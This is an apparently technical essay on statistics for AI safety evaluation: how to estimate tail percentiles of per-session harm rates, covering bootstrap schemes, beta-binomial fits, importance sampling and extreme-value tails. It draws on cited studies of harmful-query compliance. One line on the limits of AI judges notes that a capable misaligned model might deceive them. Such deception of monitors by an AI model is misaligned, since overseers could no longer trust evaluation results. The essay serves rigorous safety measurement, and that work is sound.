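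Indeed recommends the cluster bootstrap, but its simulation tested mean accuracy and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, not percentiles. The correlation between runs was also only about 0.025, which exaggerates the differences between the schemes. In the Model B example, about 90% of the variance is between users, and the cluster and hierarchical bootstraps give nearly the same results.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion for texts grouped by author. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when each had written only a few. Anglin studied small to moderate samples, whereas Indeed always used at least 100 inputs. With few clusters, the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that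 are too narrow, and the extra variation in the hierarchical bootstrap may happen to compensate. Neither result shows which scheme is better for a P95.

### A fixed set of scenarios or a wider population

All these schemes treat the users as a sample, but an evaluator may only want to know how the model behaves with these 20 users. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish the two aims in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to them.

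Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different confidence intervals. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n gives a valid standard error for generalized accuracy. The same formula makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, because it includes variation from the choice of items, which the evaluator is treating as fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

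If the set of users is fixed, the evaluator should keep all 20 users and redraw only the sessions within each. In the Model B example, P95 then has a standard error of 8 points and a 95% interval of 30% to 50%. If the evaluator also redraws users, the standard error is 33 points and the interval is 0% to 80%. When only sessions are redrawn, User 1 is in every resample, so five sessions always have harm rates of at least 60%, and P95 is the highest rate drawn from User 2.

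The narrow interval suits a developer who reruns the same scenarios after each change to a model to see whether the result differs. A release decision concerns users whom the evaluator did not simulate, so it needs the wide interval, which still assumes that the 20 users are a random sample of the relevant population. If the evaluator picked them by hand, Indeed recommends reading the interval only as a measure of how sensitive the result is to the items included.

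Keller and colleagues favour a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each item and separates variation between items from variation within them. On data from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it needs more assumptions. For a tail percentile, the estimate would depend heavily on the assumed spread of difficulty among the worst scenarios, where an evaluation has the least data.

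### When there are few clusters

An estimate based on few units can be imprecise even when the right unit is redrawn. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents stop an industrial data analysis when an earlier check has shown that the next step would be invalid. It used 97 tasks built from 15 cases, and redrew whole cases. On the first attempt, 13 models made the right choice in 19% of the 676 decisions that called for stopping or changing course, with a 95% interval of 8% to 30%. If the decisions had been independent, the interval would have run from about 16% to 22%.

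In tests by Peng and colleagues, the 95% bootstrap interval covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. An interval based on the clustered standard error and Student's t distribution covered it 93% to 95% of the time.

Two known weaknesses of the bootstrap can explain the shortfall. With C clusters, the bootstrap variance of a mean is too small by a factor of (C − 1)/C. The bootstrap also doesn't account for the error in estimating that variance from few clusters. A t interval does, by extending 2.20 standard errors on either side with 12 clusters instead of the usual 1.96. If cluster averages were normally distributed, these two effects alone would reduce coverage to about 91% with 12 clusters, 92% with 15 and 93% with 20. Peng and colleagues found the same figures for 12 and 15 clusters.

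With 20 simulated users, the cluster bootstrap loses only about two points of coverage for a mean. It should lose much more for a tail percentile. Every user contributes to the mean, but P95 depends on the few who produce the worst sessions, and the evaluation may include none of them. If 5% of users account for all the sessions above the true P95, a sample of 20 users misses them 36% of the time. Every resample then misses them too, so the cluster bootstrap interval for P95 covers the true value in only about 64% of evaluations. Using a t distribution can't correct this, because the missing users don't affect the estimated variance.

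Published simulations suggest the same thing, although none tests this exact case. *DMAIC-Bench* reports rates, not percentiles. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated code audits, simulates cluster bootstrap intervals for single rates. Their coverage was close to 95% at the rates in the study's main results, but only about 80% when the true rate was 3%. Estimating P95 by redrawing clusters also involves a rare event, because only 5% of sessions lie above P95. *Composite empirical likelihood for multisample clustered data* (2016) tests percentiles directly, using a cluster bootstrap based on empirical likelihood. The bootstrap's coverage fell to 90.6% in the most difficult case.

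### More scenarios or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between adding scenarios and running existing ones more often. If a session costs the same whether or not its scenario is new, one session per scenario gives the most precise estimate for any positive ρ. Repeats make sense when new scenarios are expensive to write and check.

How much repeats help depends on ρ. For a mean, k runs of each scenario multiply the width of the interval by

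√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

compared with one run of each. The factor never falls below √ρ, however many runs the evaluator adds, whereas adding scenarios has no such limit. Indeed measured ρ for the difference in accuracy between two ways of prompting five small language models. On mathematics questions, it was 0.89 for Gemma 3 12B, and five runs left the interval 97% as wide as one run. For Qwen 3 8B it was 0.02, and five runs reduced the width to 46%. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs, partly in order to estimate ρ.

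Two sets of questions can have the same average score but different values of ρ. NIST's summary describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% on both word problems about simple tables and questions about whether arguments were logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more between questions and less between repeated answers to the same question. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the logic set, and adding new questions would help more on the table set.

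Suppose a new simulated user costs as much to create as five sessions cost to run, and the evaluator can afford the equivalent of 200 sessions. The options include:

| Sessions per user | Users | Effective sessions if ρ = 0.5 | Effective sessions if ρ = 1 | Chance of missing a type that makes up 5% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 18% |
| 2 | 28 | 37 | 28 | 24% |
| 3 | 25 | 38 | 25 | 28% |
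| 5 | 20 | 33 | 20 | 36% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the four designs are almost equally good, and two or three sessions per user are slightly better than one or five. The correlation for P95 can be 1 even when the harm rates are weakly correlated, and then repeat sessions with the same user add nothing to the estimate. The evaluator can't easily tell which case applies, because only about five of 100 sessions exceed P95, too few to show whether they cluster by user.

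For a tail percentile, it is safer to use most sessions for new scenarios and repeat only a small random subset of them, to measure how much outcomes vary within a scenario. Wilks's minimum of 59 sessions then becomes a minimum of 59 scenarios. With fewer, the chance of missing a type of scenario that makes up 5% of the population is above 5%, no matter how many times the evaluator runs each scenario.

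## Chance variation within a session

The intervals in the previous sections allow for chance in which sessions an evaluator runs. The observed harm rate within each session also varies by chance. A rate from 20 outputs only estimates the session's true rate, which is the rate the evaluator would find by sampling unlimited outputs under the same conditions. Sessions whose observed rates exceed their true rates by chance rank higher than they should, so an upper percentile of the observed rates is often higher than the same percentile of the true rates.

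### True and observed rates

Suppose every session of a new model, Model E, has a true rate of 5%, and its outputs are independent. The true P95 is then also 5%. In 100 sessions of 20 outputs, the binomial distribution predicts about 36 sessions with no harmful output, 38 with one, 19 with two, six with three, and one or two with more. A session has at most two harmful outputs with probability 92.5% and at most three with probability 98.4%, so the observed P95 is three outputs out of 20, or 15%.

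Running more sessions makes this figure more stable but no more correct. With 100 sessions, the sample P95 is 15% in about 77% of evaluations and 10% in nearly all the others. With 1,000 sessions it is 15% in 99.9% of evaluations, and a bootstrap interval would shrink to that value too. Only more outputs per session bring the figure closer to 5%:

| Outputs per session | Observed P95 of Model E |
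|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 200 | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 5.8% |

If one team tested this model with sessions of 20 outputs and another with sessions of 200, their reported P95 values would differ by a factor of two. A P95 of session harm rates therefore means little without the session length.

The observed P95 of 15% describes what users experience if they also have conversations of 20 replies, because about one in 13 of those conversations will contain three or more harmful replies. It is misleading as evidence that some kinds of conversation are three times as dangerous as the average. Model E's worst sessions differ from its others only by chance, so a developer could not learn what went wrong by reading them.

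### How much of the spread is noise

The variance of the observed rates has two parts:

variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average of θ(1 − θ)/m

Here θ is a session's true rate and m is its number of outputs. The last term is the binomial noise, which shrinks as sessions get longer. The evaluator can't observe θ, but can estimate the variance of the true rates from the mean x̄ and variance s² of the observed rates:

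(m s² − x̄(1 − x̄)) / (m − 1)

Model E's observed rates vary only because of noise, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, so this estimate is zero on average. Noise accounts for less than 3% of the variance for Model B, which has 92 harmless sessions and eight very harmful ones. Its observed rates have a standard deviation of 18.0 points, and the formula gives 17.7 points for the true rates.

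Noise still affects the session that sets Model B's P95. Ten of that session's 20 outputs were harmful, and a Clopper–Pearson interval for its true rate runs from 27% to 73%.

How far noise raises P95 depends on how much the true rates differ. All three models below have a mean harm rate of 5%:

| Model | True session rates | True P95 | Observed P95, 20 outputs | Observed P95, 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
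| Model E | 5% in every session | 5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Model F | Spread smoothly, most below 5% | 14.6% | 20% | 15% |
| Model G | 50% in one session out of ten, 0% in the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Noise triples Model E's P95 and raises Model F's by about a third. It leaves Model G's unchanged because the 95th percentile falls in the middle of the harmful group, where random increases and decreases roughly cancel.

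### The beta-binomial model

A percentile depends on the whole distribution of true rates, and the variance gives only its spread. The most common way to estimate the distribution is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each session draws its true rate from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and that the session's outputs are then independent, each harmful with that probability. The mean true rate is α/(α + β), and the rates differ less between sessions when α + β is large. The probability of k harmful outputs out of m is

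P(k) = C(m, k) × B(k + α, m − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from m, and B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The evaluator finds the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, and reads P95 from the fitted beta distribution.

Model F's true rates follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 19. With 20 outputs per session, its observed rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and noise makes up exactly half of the variance. Removing the noise leaves a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The beta distribution with that standard deviation and a mean of 5% has a P95 of 14.6%, which matches the P95 of the true rates.

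Two shortcuts give the wrong P95. One is to fit a beta distribution directly to the observed rates, which gives about 19% for Model F. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* because it treats every observed rate as free of noise. The other is to correct each session separately and then rank the corrected rates. The best estimate of a session's true rate is (α + k)/(α + β + m), so a session with four harmful outputs has an observed rate of 20% but an estimated true rate of 12.5%. Each estimate averages over the session's possible true rates, so the estimates vary less than the true rates do, and their P95, also 12.5%, is too low.

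*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 attempts at each of 10,000 true success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The beta-binomial fit recovered the even spread. An earlier method, which sorted the observed rates into bins before fitting, put too much weight on low rates.

Feng and colleagues simulated 159 prompts with α = 0.4 and β = 4. Ten attempts per prompt gave much better estimates of the two parameters than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000. The model also handles sessions of different lengths, so a two-step agent task has much less influence on the fit than a 20-reply conversation.

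The fit is itself considerably uncertain with 100 sessions. Model E's true rate is the same in every session, but chance could easily produce a fitted standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The fitted P95 would then be nearly 10%. That is closer to the true 5% than the observed 15% is, but an evaluator who reports the fitted P95 should also report an interval for it.

### When outputs influence one another

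The beta-binomial model assumes that outputs are independent once the session's true rate is fixed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same assumption about repeated answers to a reasoning question, which is reasonable because each answer starts afresh. In a conversation, however, every output depends on what came before, and Kazdan and colleagues note that their method excludes attempts that depend on earlier ones.

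A harmful reply may make the next one more likely, for instance because the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. If each Model E session consisted of five independent blocks of four outputs, with each block either all harmful or all harmless, the observed P95 would rise from 15% to 20%. The variance formula would estimate the standard deviation of the true rates at 8.7 points, even though every session has a true rate of 5%.

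Counts alone are not enough to tell whether sessions differ from the start or each harmful output makes later ones more likely. The beta-binomial distribution also arises from drawing balls from an urn that begins with α balls representing harmful outputs and β representing harmless ones. After each draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same kind. With α = 1 and β = 19, the first output is harmful with probability 5%, and if it is, the second is harmful with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. All sessions start out identical in this process, yet the number of harmful outputs has exactly the same distribution as for Model F.

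Rerunning scenarios can distinguish the two explanations. If some scenarios are more dangerous than others, one that went badly is likely to go badly again. If instead one harmful output makes later ones in the same session more likely, a rerun starts with the same 5% chance of harm as any other run. This is another reason to repeat a small random subset of scenarios.

The harm probability can also vary from turn to turn. This makes the noise smaller than the binomial formula predicts, so subtracting binomial noise can overcorrect. Model A, which produced exactly one harmful output in every session, is the extreme case. If the same scripted question always caused the harm and the other 19 never did, chance would play no part, and the variance formula would give a negative result.

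An evaluator can check the worst sessions more directly by restoring each conversation to the point just before an output and sampling that output again. Ten new samples at each of 20 points give 200 outputs per session, which reduces the standard error of a 5% rate from 4.9 to 1.5 percentage points. Because the new samples were not used to select the session, they show whether it was dangerous or had a high rate of harmful outputs by chance. The results apply only to the path the conversation took, including any earlier harmful replies.

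### Repeated answers to the same prompt

When a test consists of a single prompt with no conversation, the evaluator can estimate the true rate of harmful outputs by sending the prompt many times. Several studies have done this and show how misleading a single answer can be.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its numbers have changed between versions; the numbers below are from the version of 15 October 2026. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label.

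For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed across the five seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. About 89% of the requests involving copyright were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. True rates therefore differ greatly between prompts, which an average across all of them hides.

Larsen also found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of its 20 answers 92.5% of the time. With three answers, agreement rose to 95.1%. These figures are less useful for a tail percentile, because a request that produced full compliance in five of 20 answers would count as a refusal if the other 15 were refusals. The judge also caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for nine of those requests.

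Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 90 prompts from 18 risk categories 100 times each at temperature 0. In a conventional test with three answers per prompt, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%.

Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide such differences, but the number of repeats can't be the whole explanation, because an average over three answers has the same expected value as an average over 100. Applying the study's scoring scale to the 100-answer labels gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS, well below the scores from three answers. Differences in how the two stages judged the answers are a more likely cause of this gap than chance.

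Repeating a prompt helps find the ones that fail only sometimes. A prompt with a 10% failure rate produces three clean answers 73% of the time. For every model Broadwater tested, fewer prompts had a perfect record after the repeated sampling than in the three-answer test.

The comparison between the two models also depends on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
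|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater treats each answer as an independent trial but calls this an approximation, and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too low if answers are correlated. The 9,000 answers per model also come from only 90 prompts, so they are much better evidence about those prompts than about others.

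### Predicting many attempts from few

Noise can also hide the risk from prompts with a low probability of harm. A prompt with a 0.2% chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt will produce none in 100 attempts 82% of the time, giving an observed rate of zero. Over 1,000 attempts, the same prompt has an 86% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, but an evaluator who relied on the observed rate would predict none.

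Feng and colleagues use the beta-binomial model to avoid this error. Their method, SABER, predicts the share of harmful requests that will produce at least one harmful answer within N attempts. For large N, this share is approximately

1 − c N^(−α)

where α is the first parameter of the fitted beta distribution and c depends on both parameters. If the evaluator has already measured the share after n attempts, c is unnecessary. The share of requests with no harmful answer simply shrinks by a factor of (n/N)^α. Suppose 40% of requests have produced harm after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. After 1,000 attempts, the remaining 60% should fall to 60% × 0.1^0.3, or about 30%, so the predicted share is 70%.

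The researchers tested SABER on 159 requests and two target models, in twelve combinations of model, judge and way of making the requests. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share after 1,000. SABER's error averaged 1.66 percentage points and was about six at most, while predictions that used the observed rates directly were off by an average of 12.04 points. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's average error as 1.25, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.) In one combination, the true share was 75.2%, SABER's prediction was 74.3%, and the prediction from the observed rates was 63.4%.

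The fit also stayed fairly accurate with fewer requests. Using 80 of the 159 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and using 40 raised it to 2.9. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests under one procedure and may change if either does.

SABER's accuracy only indirectly supports using the beta-binomial model to estimate P95. The growth in risk over many attempts depends on how many requests have probabilities close to zero, which α describes. But P95 depends on the high end of the distribution, and a beta distribution can fit one end well and the other badly.

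### Ten thousand answers to each query

The largest set of repeated samples comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They took 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any text designed to get past safeguards, and put them to five models trained to refuse such requests. Each model first gave one answer per query with random sampling switched off, and then 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer:

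| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of queries with a harmful answer rose from five to about 232. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same value in the first column but differ by ten points in the second, so a single answer per query could not show the difference between them.

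The 74% in the second column is the share of queries, not of answers, with an elicitation probability high enough for a harmful answer to appear in 10,000 attempts. Like a maximum, this figure can rise but not fall as the evaluator adds samples.

It is also very sensitive to false alarms by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe queries would appear to have produced harm. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that the real false-alarm rate was lower. The same judge found no harmful answer to 82% of the queries, which implies a rate of at most about one in 50,000 if it is the same for every query. But the judge may make more mistakes on another model's answers.

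### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw answers from a variant of the tested model that is more prone to harm, and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and q(x) is the probability that the variant gives it, the estimate from k answers is

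(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. A harmful answer that the variant gives 1,000 times as often as the tested model counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer.

Suppose the tested model's true harm probability is one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, the evaluator would see no harmful answer 95% of the time. Now suppose half of the variant's answers are harmful, and the variant is 5,000 times as likely as the tested model to produce each of them. Then 500 samples from the variant would contain about 250 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate would be close to one in 10,000. Its standard error would be under 5% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about five million samples to be that precise.

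Real gains are smaller because the weights vary, and a few answers with large weights can dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of the queries to choose the variant that kept this variation low. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. This included probabilities of around one in 10,000, which they estimated with 500 samples. They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in two models, with 20 innocent but leading queries for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

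The estimate is correct on average only if the variant can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. If the variant almost never gives one kind of harmful answer, most estimates will leave that kind out and be too low. These estimates may also be close together, so a small spread doesn't prove that they cover every kind of harmful answer.

The comparison with ordinary sampling is weakest for the rarest harms. Finding one harmful answer in 10,000 samples gives a 95% interval for the harm rate of about 0.0003% to 0.06%, so ordinary sampling is an imprecise benchmark at that level. The researchers also left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm. Nobody has checked the method's estimates for those queries, although it would save the most effort on them.

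The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* had already compared importance sampling with a method called activation extrapolation. The rare event in that study was a single word or word fragment, so it did not need a judge. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any answer that the judge labels harmful.

### Paraphrases and unseen queries

Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a query matters. Another language model wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, with no attempt to make them more effective at eliciting harm. The paraphrases changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Phi-4's estimate rose from about five in a trillion to 0.15%.

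The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be high partly by chance, just as the worst sessions in an evaluation are partly unlucky. The researchers therefore checked a subset of 100 queries with ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers to each original query and to its most dangerous paraphrase. These are the shares that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Most dangerous paraphrase |
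|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The differences between wordings are too large to be due to chance, so a precise estimate for one wording is of little use in predicting what the next user will get by asking the same thing differently.

Angell and colleagues then tried to predict risk on queries the evaluator had not tested. Let F(t) be the share of queries with a harm probability of t or lower. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is

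1 − F(t)ⁿ

This uses the same reasoning as Wilks's formula. The researchers pooled all 7,725 paraphrases, estimated F from a random 30% of them, and predicted the worst probability among samples from the other 70%. The predictions were close to the actual results at several thresholds.

This was a fairly easy test. If the split was over individual paraphrases, as the description suggests, nearly every original query had paraphrases in both groups. In that case, the result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests. A harder test would keep all the paraphrases of a query in the same group, so that the method had to predict risk for new subjects. The formula also cannot extrapolate beyond the worst query tested. Doing so requires extreme-value forecasting of the kind Jones and colleagues use.

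### Applying the method to whole sessions

Angell and colleagues state several limits. The method needs access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators who can only send queries do not. The experiments covered relatively small models that answer without extended reasoning. AI judges assigned all the labels. These judges make mistakes, and a capable misaligned model might deceive them. The queries came from fixed sets, so the results do not show how often harm would occur in ordinary use.

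The most important limit for session-based evaluations is that every query was a single turn. Angell and colleagues suggest that a simulated user could extend the method to conversations. A session's weight would then be the product of its outputs' weights, which would vary far more than any one of them. If the logarithm of each output's weight independently followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample size would be about 37% of the actual size for single outputs and about two billionths of it for sessions of 20 outputs. Importance sampling over whole sessions would work only if the variant stayed much closer to the tested model, or replaced it for just a few of the outputs.

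## What the assumed distribution does to the estimate

An evaluator who can't collect thousands of extra samples can instead assume a shape for the distribution of session rates and read extreme percentiles from the fitted curve. The assumed shape affects the estimate most where there are the fewest data. Of 100 sessions, on average five lie above the true P95 and one above the true P99. In about 90% of 100-session evaluations, none lies above the true P99.9.

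### Three curves with the same mean and spread

Suppose a model's true session rates have a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1%. Three common distributions can match both figures. Two of them are the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed, and the exponential, in which the share of sessions above a given rate falls by the same factor with each additional percentage point.

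| Distribution | P95 | P99 | P99.9 | Tail average, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Lognormal | 2.8% | 4.9% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| Exponential | 3.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 4.0% |

The P95 values differ by at most 0.4 points, which is about the standard error of a P95 estimated from 100 sessions. At P99.9, the lognormal value is more than twice the normal one. The exponential distribution has the highest P95, but the lognormal has the highest P99 and P99.9. A good match at P95 therefore helps little in choosing a distribution for P99.9.

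The normal distribution is the easiest to rule out, because it gives 16% of sessions a negative harm rate. People still assume it when they estimate P95 as the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations.

Choosing between the other two distributions, the exponential and the lognormal, is harder. If the evaluator knew every session's true rate exactly, 100 sessions would usually be enough to tell them apart, because they differ near zero. About 10% of sessions have a rate below 0.1% under the exponential, compared with 1% under the lognormal. But this difference is among the safest sessions, and a model's rates could resemble one distribution near zero and the other in the upper tail.

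With sessions of 20 outputs, even that difference disappears, and the observed P95 is 5% under both curves. Under each, about 83% of sessions contain no harmful output, 14% contain one, and just under 3% contain more.

### A harmless group and a harmful one

All three curves assume that harm varies smoothly from one session to the next. Suppose instead that most sessions are harmless, and that the rest all have a harm rate of 60%. P95 then depends only on whether the harmful group makes up more than 5% of sessions:

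| Share of harmful sessions | True P95 | P95 from a fitted normal curve | Tail average, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| 4% | 0% | 22% | 48% |
| 6% | 60% | 27% | 60% |
| 8% | 60% | 32% | 60% |

The normal curve has the correct mean and standard deviation in every row, but its P95 is never close. It is too high when the harmful group is small and too low when the group is large. A lognormal curve can't be fitted because the data contain zeros, and zero has no logarithm.

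With 100 sessions, chance can easily put the estimated P95 on the wrong side of the jump between 0% and 60%. If 6% of a model's sessions are harmful, 44% of evaluations this size will find five or fewer harmful sessions and report a P95 of 0%. If 4% are harmful, 21% of evaluations will find six or more and report 60%.

The harm rates within the harmful group usually vary too. If the group makes up a share h of all sessions, and h is above 5%, the overall P95 is the harmful group's own percentile at the fraction

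1 − 0.05/h

This fraction is 0.375 for Model B, which had eight harmful sessions out of 100, with rates between 30% and 90%. The third-lowest of the eight rates is 50%, which matches the P95 reported earlier.

This formula separates how often sessions are harmful from how harmful they are. The exact interval for Model B's harmful share was 3.5% to 15.2%. At the lower end P95 is 0%, and at the upper end it is the 67th percentile of the harmful group, which is 80%. P95 would have this range even if the evaluator knew the spread of harm within the group exactly. Assuming two groups makes the source of the uncertainty clearer but does not reduce it.

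### Evidence of groups in chatbot conversations

An audit of mental-health chatbots offers some evidence that real sessions fall into groups. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. Each talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns. An AI judge scored the chatbot's behaviour in each turn from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

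The researchers then used k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups with similar values. They describe four patterns:

- low risk, with almost no escalation;
- gradual escalation over the conversation;
- early escalation, where concerning behaviour appeared after the first turn and stayed high;
- recovery, where the score rose and then fell.

These patterns would produce different session harm rates. If an evaluator counts every turn with a score of at least 7 as harmful, a ten-turn conversation that reaches 7 on the second turn and stays there has a harm rate of 90%. The rate is 50% for one that reaches 7 on the sixth turn and stays there, 30% for one that recovers after three bad turns, and 0% for a low-risk conversation.

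The audit also suggests how groups could form. Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply to reach a score of 7 with a safer one in about 500 conversations, then let each conversation continue. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower than those in unaltered copies, and the difference lasted at least five turns. This fits the possibility that one harmful output makes later ones more likely, which can separate conversations that start out alike.

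The evidence for four separate groups is weak. k-means produces as many groups as the analyst requests, even from data that vary smoothly. The researchers chose four because that number had the highest average silhouette width, a measure from −1 to 1 of how well each case fits its own group compared with the nearest other one. Four groups scored only 0.323, so they overlap considerably, and three groups scored almost as well, at 0.305.

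Filling in short conversations may also have sharpened the patterns. Many conversations ended early because the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, and the researchers repeated the last score for the remaining turns, up to turn ten. When they instead continued 766 conversations to the full ten turns, 83.5% stayed in the same group.

The four patterns also come from pooled data on nine chatbots of very different quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was uniformly safe, while Grok 4 had the highest scores, so some of the grouping reflects differences between chatbots. Someone testing a single model should plot its session rates before assuming either a smooth curve or separate groups.

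### The generalized Pareto tail

Extreme-value theory avoids having to describe all the sessions with one curve. The evaluator picks a high threshold u and models only the amounts by which sessions exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The share of excesses no larger than y is then

G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

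where σ sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential 1 − e^(−y/σ).

To get a percentile, let ζ be the share of all sessions above u. The percentile at fraction p, for any p above 1 − ζ, is

u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/(1 − p))^ξ − 1]

or u + σ ln(ζ/(1 − p)) when ξ is zero. The ratio ζ/(1 − p) measures how far the estimate goes beyond the threshold. If 10% of sessions are above u, the ratio is 2 for P95, 10 for P99 and 100 for P99.9.

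The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly harm grows as sessions get rarer. When ξ is zero, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2.3σ to the harm. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and each tenfold increase adds more than the last. When ξ is negative, harm has an upper limit of u + σ/|ξ|.

Suppose the threshold is 20%, ten of 100 sessions exceed it, and σ is ten points:

| Shape ξ | P95 | P99 | P99.9 |
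|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 26% | 37% | 45% |
| 0 | 27% | 43% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 28% | 53% | 119% |

The last entry is impossible, because a harm rate can't exceed 100%. The range of shapes in the table is also narrow compared with the uncertainty in ξ. The usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of sessions above the threshold. With ten such sessions and a true ξ of zero, the standard error is 0.32, so the first and last rows are each about one standard error from the middle.

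A high threshold may leave only four or five sessions to fit, but a low one includes ordinary sessions that may not follow the tail's shape.

The theory describes what happens as the threshold rises without limit, and real thresholds may be too low for it to apply. In the limit, the lognormal distribution has a ξ of zero, the same as the exponential. But an exponential tail drawn through the P90 and P95 of the lognormal distribution in the first table gives a P99.9 of 6.9%, while the true value is 9.3%. For the normal distribution, the same method gives 4.7%, while the true value is 4.1%.

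### The ceiling at 100%

Because harm rates have a maximum, their distribution can't have a positive ξ in the limit. This makes little difference when the rates are low. In Model F, from the previous section, the true rates have a mean of 5% and the share of sessions above a rate x is (1 − x)^19, which is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = −1/19. Its P99.9 is 30%, compared with 35% for an exponential distribution with the same mean.

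The 100% maximum matters much more when several sessions have rates near it. One remedy is to accept only fits whose upper limit is 100% or less. Another is to convert each rate r to its logit, log(r/(1 − r)), which has no maximum, and then convert the resulting percentile back into a rate.

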